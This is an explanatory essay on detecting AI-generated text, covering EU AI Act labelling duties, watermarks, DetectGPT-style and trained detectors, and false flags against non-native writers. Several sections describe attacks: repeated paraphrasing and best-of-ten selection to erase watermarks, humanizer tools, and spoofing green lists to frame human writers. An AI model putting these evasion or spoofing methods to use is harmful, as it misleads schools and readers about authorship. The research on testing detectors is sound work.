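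Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Article 50 doesn't prescribe watermarking, but a voluntary code of practice accepts it as one technique and commits its roughly 190 signatories to providing a way to detect their output.

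People who publish AI text have a narrower duty. According to *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, they must generally disclose that the text is AI-generated only if it informs the public on certain topics of public interest and no one with legal responsibility for the publication has properly reviewed it. A student's essay would normally fall outside this rule.

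In 2023, Ghosal and colleagues suggested that all watermarked models might share one detection key. With separate keys, someone could paraphrase one model's text with another, which would weaken the first watermark and only partly add the second. But Nemecek and colleagues report that each provider that watermarks uses its own scheme and keys, with no shared way to check a text. A school would have to check an essay with every provider. If 20 detectors each independently flagged about 1% of human-written essays, such an essay would have an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. A shared key would avoid this problem, but a leak at any one company would expose every company's watermark.

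The survey's alternative was "last model responsibility", under which the company whose watermark is found in a text is responsible for it, even if another model wrote the original. Claude's watermark already works this way technically, since a translation by Claude carries the watermark no matter who wrote the source. But Anthropic says the watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and doesn't establish authorship or legal responsibility.

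Access to detectors is also limited. Aaronson complains that Google's restrictions made its watermark of little use to academics who wanted to catch cheating. Anthropic offers its detector only in a private preview, though educational organizations can apply. Neither detector would help with text from an open model if the user had switched off the watermark.

### DetectGPT and its successors

Without a developer's help, a detector has to find unintended differences between human and AI text. The simplest zero-shot method measures how probable a text is under a language model, but that probability depends heavily on the subject. A person's routine weather report may be more probable than a model's strange story. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares each text with altered copies of itself.

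The detector removes short spans of the text $s$ and has another model, T5, fill the gaps. It does this $k$ times to get copies $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_k$ and computes

$$d(s)=\frac{\log P(s)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(\tilde s_i)}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $P$ is the probability under the suspected model and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities. A model tends to pick tokens that it rates as probable, so most changes to its text make the text less probable. A person doesn't choose words by the model's ratings, so changes to human text lower its probability less consistently. If an AI text has a log-probability of −200 and its copies average −215 with a standard deviation of 5, its score is 3. A human text at −260 whose copies average −262, with the same spread, scores 0.4. The survey puts the variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ in the denominator where DetectGPT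 uses the standard deviation.

DetectGPT needs the suspected model's probability for every token, which companies often don't provide. It is also slow, since the model must score every copy. Researchers have since worked on both problems:

- Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) replaced the suspected model with other models. Among 27 they tried, the smaller ones generally worked better, and partly trained versions did better than finished ones.
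- DNA-GPT (2023) cuts a text in two, has the suspected model continue the first part several times, and counts the word sequences that these continuations share with the real second part. This works without access to probabilities.
- Fast-DetectGPT (2023) drops the rewritten copies. At each position, it compares the actual token with the alternatives that a model would have offered there, which takes far less computation.
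- AdaDetectGPT (2025) keeps that comparison but first transforms the log-probabilities with a function learned from human and AI texts. Its developers also give statistical guarantees on its error rates.

AdaDetectGPT learns from example texts, so it is not strictly zero-shot. It is close to a trained detector that takes the model's probabilities as input.

The survey also classifies questions designed to expose chatbots as zero-shot detection. One such question asks the chatbot to spell "peach" with certain letters swapped. These questions relied on weaknesses of 2023 models.

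### Trained detectors

Developers usually build a trained detector by modifying an existing language model to output a single score, then adjusting it until human and AI examples get different scores. OpenAI built its 2023 classifier this way from one of its GPT models and withdrew it the same year. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to a high false-positive rate, while Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI cited low accuracy, which also includes failures to detect AI text.

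What such a classifier learns depends on its examples. If the human texts were news articles and the AI texts were recipes, it could tell them apart just by recognizing recipes. GPT-Sentinel (2023) reduced this risk by having GPT-3.5 reword 29,395 human web texts, so that the human and AI texts covered the same subjects. Matching subjects doesn't help with new models, however. Ghosal and colleagues cite evidence that detectors designed for GPT-2 became less effective on GPT-3.

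RADAR, which Hu and colleagues published in 2023, trains a detector against an opponent. The researchers took 160,000 human web documents and had a language model continue the first 30 tokens of each. A paraphraser rewrites the AI texts, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the detector rates the result as probably human. The detector, meanwhile, learns from the human texts, the original AI texts and the paraphrases. If $D(s)$ is its estimate of the probability that a person wrote $s$, training minimizes

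$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\log D(s)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}\log(1-D(s))-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paraphrased}}\log(1-D(s))$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the AI examples. As the paraphraser improves, the detector has to rely on signs that survive rewording.

RADAR's detector starts from RoBERTa, a model built to analyse text, and its paraphraser starts from T5, which is built to generate text. Ghosal and colleagues swap the two models in their account.

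## How detectors fare under rewording and in use

The detector RADAR trains against a paraphraser because rewording is an easy way to disguise AI text. Detection may still succeed if enough of the original word choices remain and the text is long enough.

### How rewording dilutes a watermark

When someone rewords a text with a green-list watermark, each new token is green only by chance. The green share $g$ therefore drifts back towards $\gamma$, the share expected in ordinary writing. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give a formula for the amount of text needed to reach a given $z$. In terms of $g$, it is

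$$T=\frac{z^2\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}{(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the threshold is $z=4$. A text with 65% green tokens needs about 180 tokens to reach the threshold. If rewording cuts the green share to 55%, the excess over chance is a third as large, so the text needs nine times as many tokens, or about 1,600. At that length, only about half of such texts would reach the threshold, because their average score is 4. Catching 90% of them would take about 2,800 tokens. If rewording cuts the green share to 50%, the level expected by chance, adding more text does not help.

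### Repeated paraphrasing

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* measures how rewording affects the detection of watermarked passages of about 300 tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 99.8% of the originals. After one rewording, it caught 80.7% of the passages reworded by a specialized paraphrasing model and 54.6% of those reworded by a small chat model. After five rounds, it caught less than 20%.

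Human raters gave 70% of the specialized model's paraphrases one of the top two marks on a five-point scale for preserving content, and 89% for grammar and quality. The content figure was lower, at 61%, in the fifth round of paraphrasing, when the watermark was hardest to detect. But a question-answering model still got 95.5% of its answers right from fifth-round paraphrases, compared with 97% from the original passages.

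Ghosal and colleagues also report that paraphrasing reduced DetectGPT's accuracy by 71%. This number matches a fall in AUROC from 96.5% to 25.2% in the introduction to Sadasivan and colleagues' paper, so it is a drop of 71 percentage points in AUROC, not accuracy. The main text of that paper gives an AUROC of 59.8% after a single paraphrase.

The lower value probably comes from a harder test, though the paper doesn't say so. In that test, the attacker made ten paraphrases of each text, saw the detector's score for each and kept the one with the lowest score. This selection alone can push AUROC below 0.5. If the paraphrases scored independently and exactly like human texts, the lowest of ten would outscore a random human text only one time in 11, for an AUROC of 0.09. Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, make a different mistake by attributing the 0.598 to repeated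 paraphrasing.

OpenAI's larger RoBERTa classifier, a trained detector, was less affected by paraphrasing. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected all the AI texts before the attack, about 92% after one paraphrase, and 80% when the attacker could choose among ten paraphrases. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that this detector had an advantage because its training data included the human articles in their test.

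### Databases and longer texts

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness and proposed the retrieval detector as a remedy. On text from GPT-2, their strongest paraphrases cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% and the green-list watermark's from 100% to 57.2%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Ghosal and colleagues misreport the watermark's fall of 42.8 percentage points as 52.8%, which is the detection rate that remained for another model, OPT-13B.

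With 15 million stored outputs, the retrieval detector caught 97% of the paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80% in one based on Wikipedia, again at a 1% false-positive rate. With 1 million outputs, it caught 98% and 90%. The decline matters because a popular chatbot may produce millions of outputs a day. The detector also needed text of at least about 50 tokens to work well.

The impossibility result limits detection only when human and AI text are close, and a database of stored answers separates them. A close match to a stored answer is far more likely to come from someone who received that answer than from an independent writer. Krishna and colleagues therefore overstate the conflict when they say that their retrieval detector "directly contradicts" the result because its accuracy doesn't depend on how human the text sounds. Repeated rewording also weakens retrieval. Sadasivan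 and colleagues found that it caught almost everything after one paraphrase, but only about 60% or less after five.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much text a detector needs, because paraphrases usually keep some phrases from the original. They asked 14 graduate students to reword watermarked answers to remove the watermark, with prizes for the best. The students did better than the paraphrasing software, but the detector still recognized their versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That is around 600 English words, so a long essay could be enough but a product review would not.

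They also hid watermarked passages inside longer human documents. The watermark did better than retrieval on these, particularly when the detector searched for the stretch of text with the highest $z$. Retrieval became less reliable as the human text made the document less like the stored answer. Retrieval matched or beat the watermark on machine paraphrases.

These results are consistent with the experiment with five rounds of rewording, because the students and the software reworded each text only once, and every further round can remove more of the original phrases. Ghosal and colleagues concede that endless random paraphrasing would eventually erase any watermark, but say it would also change the meaning. The ratings only partly support them, since detection collapsed well before most of the content was lost.

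### Can any watermark survive?

A better watermark might resist rewording, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove a general limit. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the output. They show that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can tell whether a candidate text is still a good answer to the prompt.
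- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to almost any other.

The attacker keeps making changes and rejects those that lower the quality. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers. A detector with a low false-positive rate can't flag many of those answers, so the watermark is almost certainly gone. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which watermark the developer used. Zhang and colleagues removed three existing text watermarks this way with only minor loss of quality.

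The second assumption is more demanding. It is plausible for an essay question with thousands of good answers, but not for a question with only one. Sadasivan and colleagues also point out that the attack preserves quality but not meaning, so it may replace one good essay with a different one. This would suit a student who needs any passable essay, but not someone spreading a particular claim. The theorem doesn't apply to people who copy a chatbot's answer without trying to hide it, and a watermark can still catch them.

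### Spoofing

Spoofing, which makes detectors flag human-written text as AI-generated, weakens a positive result as evidence. The probability calculation behind a watermark test assumes that the writer didn't know the watermark's pattern. Someone who has learned part of the pattern can write text that matches it, and the small theoretical chance of a false alarm is then no evidence of who wrote the text.

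*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* demonstrates a spoofing attack on the version of the green-list watermark that uses one preceding token. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a model a million times to estimate the green lists that follow 181 common words, and built a tool to help people write with words from those lists. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so the spoofed human texts nearly always scored higher than real watermarked ones. Ghosal and colleagues note that nobody had yet shown such an attack on watermarks that use longer contexts, and that Christ and colleagues had proved it infeasible against their own watermark.

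Retrieval is easier to spoof because it tolerates rewording. If an accuser asks the chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay, the provider stores the paraphrase, and the student's original then matches it. This worked every time in Sadasivan and colleagues' tests. A record of when the provider stored each output would help the student if they could prove when they wrote the essay. Without such evidence, a match shows only that the two texts are related, not which came first.

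### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

Detectors can wrongly flag human writing even when no one is trying to fool them. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

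The likely cause is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds a text. Many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which tend to lower perplexity. The two groups of essays differed in other ways too, so Liang and colleagues also changed the wording within each group. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the share flagged as AI rose to 57%.

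Ghosal and colleagues describe the native speakers' texts as college essays, an error that also appears in the original paper's discussion section. More importantly, the 61% comes from a small sample and from detectors of early 2023, most of them based on GPT-2, so it can't serve as an estimate for the detectors of 2026. A low average error rate doesn't show that the bias has gone, either, unless the test includes separate results for non-native writers.

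The survey's claim that watermark tests escape this bias has another weakness besides fixed green lists. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarks with three families of models in 11 languages. They report that the usual assumption of independent tokens fails across languages. Instead of relying on that assumption, they set thresholds from unwatermarked output, aiming for 1% false positives.

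A single threshold for all languages worked unevenly. In one setting, a watermark designed to survive translation was detected in 82% of Hindi texts and 17% of English ones. The average across languages was 22% with the shared threshold, which was wrong for most of them, and 79% when each language had its own. When chat models answered native speakers' prompts, SynthID-Text did best, averaging over 90% on two models and 60% on the third. *MirrorMark* (2026) also reports a threshold problem, in which a threshold from another language produced too many false positives on Chinese text.

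Both studies used unwatermarked AI text as the baseline, so neither tests whether watermark detectors are unfair to non-native writers of English. They show that the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can depend on the text. The survey's argument holds only if the rate stays the same across texts, so its description of watermark detection as "unaffected" is too strong.

### Detectors since 2025

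Commercial detectors have improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, along with an open-source RoBERTa detector. Their 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The AI versions came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

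On medium and long passages, Pangram made almost no errors of either kind. Its error rates rose slightly on short passages, but it still did well on texts under 50 words. Jabarian and Imas consider OriginalityAI and GPTZero unsuitable for texts that short, and the RoBERTa detector unsuitable for any high-stakes use. Pangram also still caught AI text rewritten by a "humanizer", a tool for evading detectors, while the other two commercial detectors were vulnerable to such rewriting.

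They then capped the false positive rate and compared how much AI text each detector caught under that cap. Only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% and still detect AI text accurately. The sample is small for testing such a strict cap. Even if all 1,992 passages had been written by humans, 0.5% would be only ten of them, and within a single genre and length it would be one or two at most.

A study published in June 2026 in the International Journal for Educational Integrity also favoured Pangram. According to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the researchers ran four detectors on 160 academic papers: 40 written by humans, 40 by AI, 40 mixed, and 40 written by AI and then rewritten by a person. Pangram identified AI use in 37 of the mixed papers and 37 of the rewritten ones. Forty human papers are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because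 a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of up to about 7%.

The organizers of PAN, a long-running series of text forensics competitions, are more cautious. In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) write that detection "remains a challenge", especially across different kinds of text and when someone has disguised the model's style. In the 2025 competition, some teams built detectors and others tried to defeat them. For 2026, the organizers added a contest in which teams watermark existing texts, which are then altered in ways unknown to the teams.

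Some people can now detect AI text well too. Marina and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which five people who often used chatbots for writing judged whether 300 nonfiction articles were AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong on only one. They did far better than the students and teachers in the studies that Fraser and colleagues collected, but few schools could have five such readers check every essay.

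### What a flag is worth

Accused writers often can't check why a detector flagged them. NPR reports that a prospective client told Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, that several detectors had flagged her sample as AI-generated. McGraw says she wrote it herself and believes she lost the larger job because of the result, while the client says the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas so that her writing will look human.

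Agreement between several detectors is weaker evidence of AI authorship than it may seem, because detectors that rely on similar signals tend to make the same mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have been expected to agree on three at most.

Detectors can also mistake published human writing for machine output. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. This may be why one detector was 98.7% confident that a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book was machine-generated.

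Even a detector much better than the one in the earlier essay example can flag more innocent writers than guilty ones if few people use AI. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and that a detector catches 90% of AI essays with 1% false positives. It flags 9 guilty writers and about 10 innocent ones. The balance depends on both the false-positive rate and the number of AI essays:

| AI essays among 1,000 | False-positive rate | Guilty writers flagged | Innocent writers flagged | Flags that are correct |
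|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |

A school seldom knows how many of its students use AI, so it can't tell which row applies. The false-positive rate can also be higher for some groups than for the school as a whole. If all 10 innocent writers flagged in the first row came from a group of 100 non-native speakers, that group's rate would be about 10%, though the school's would still be 1%.
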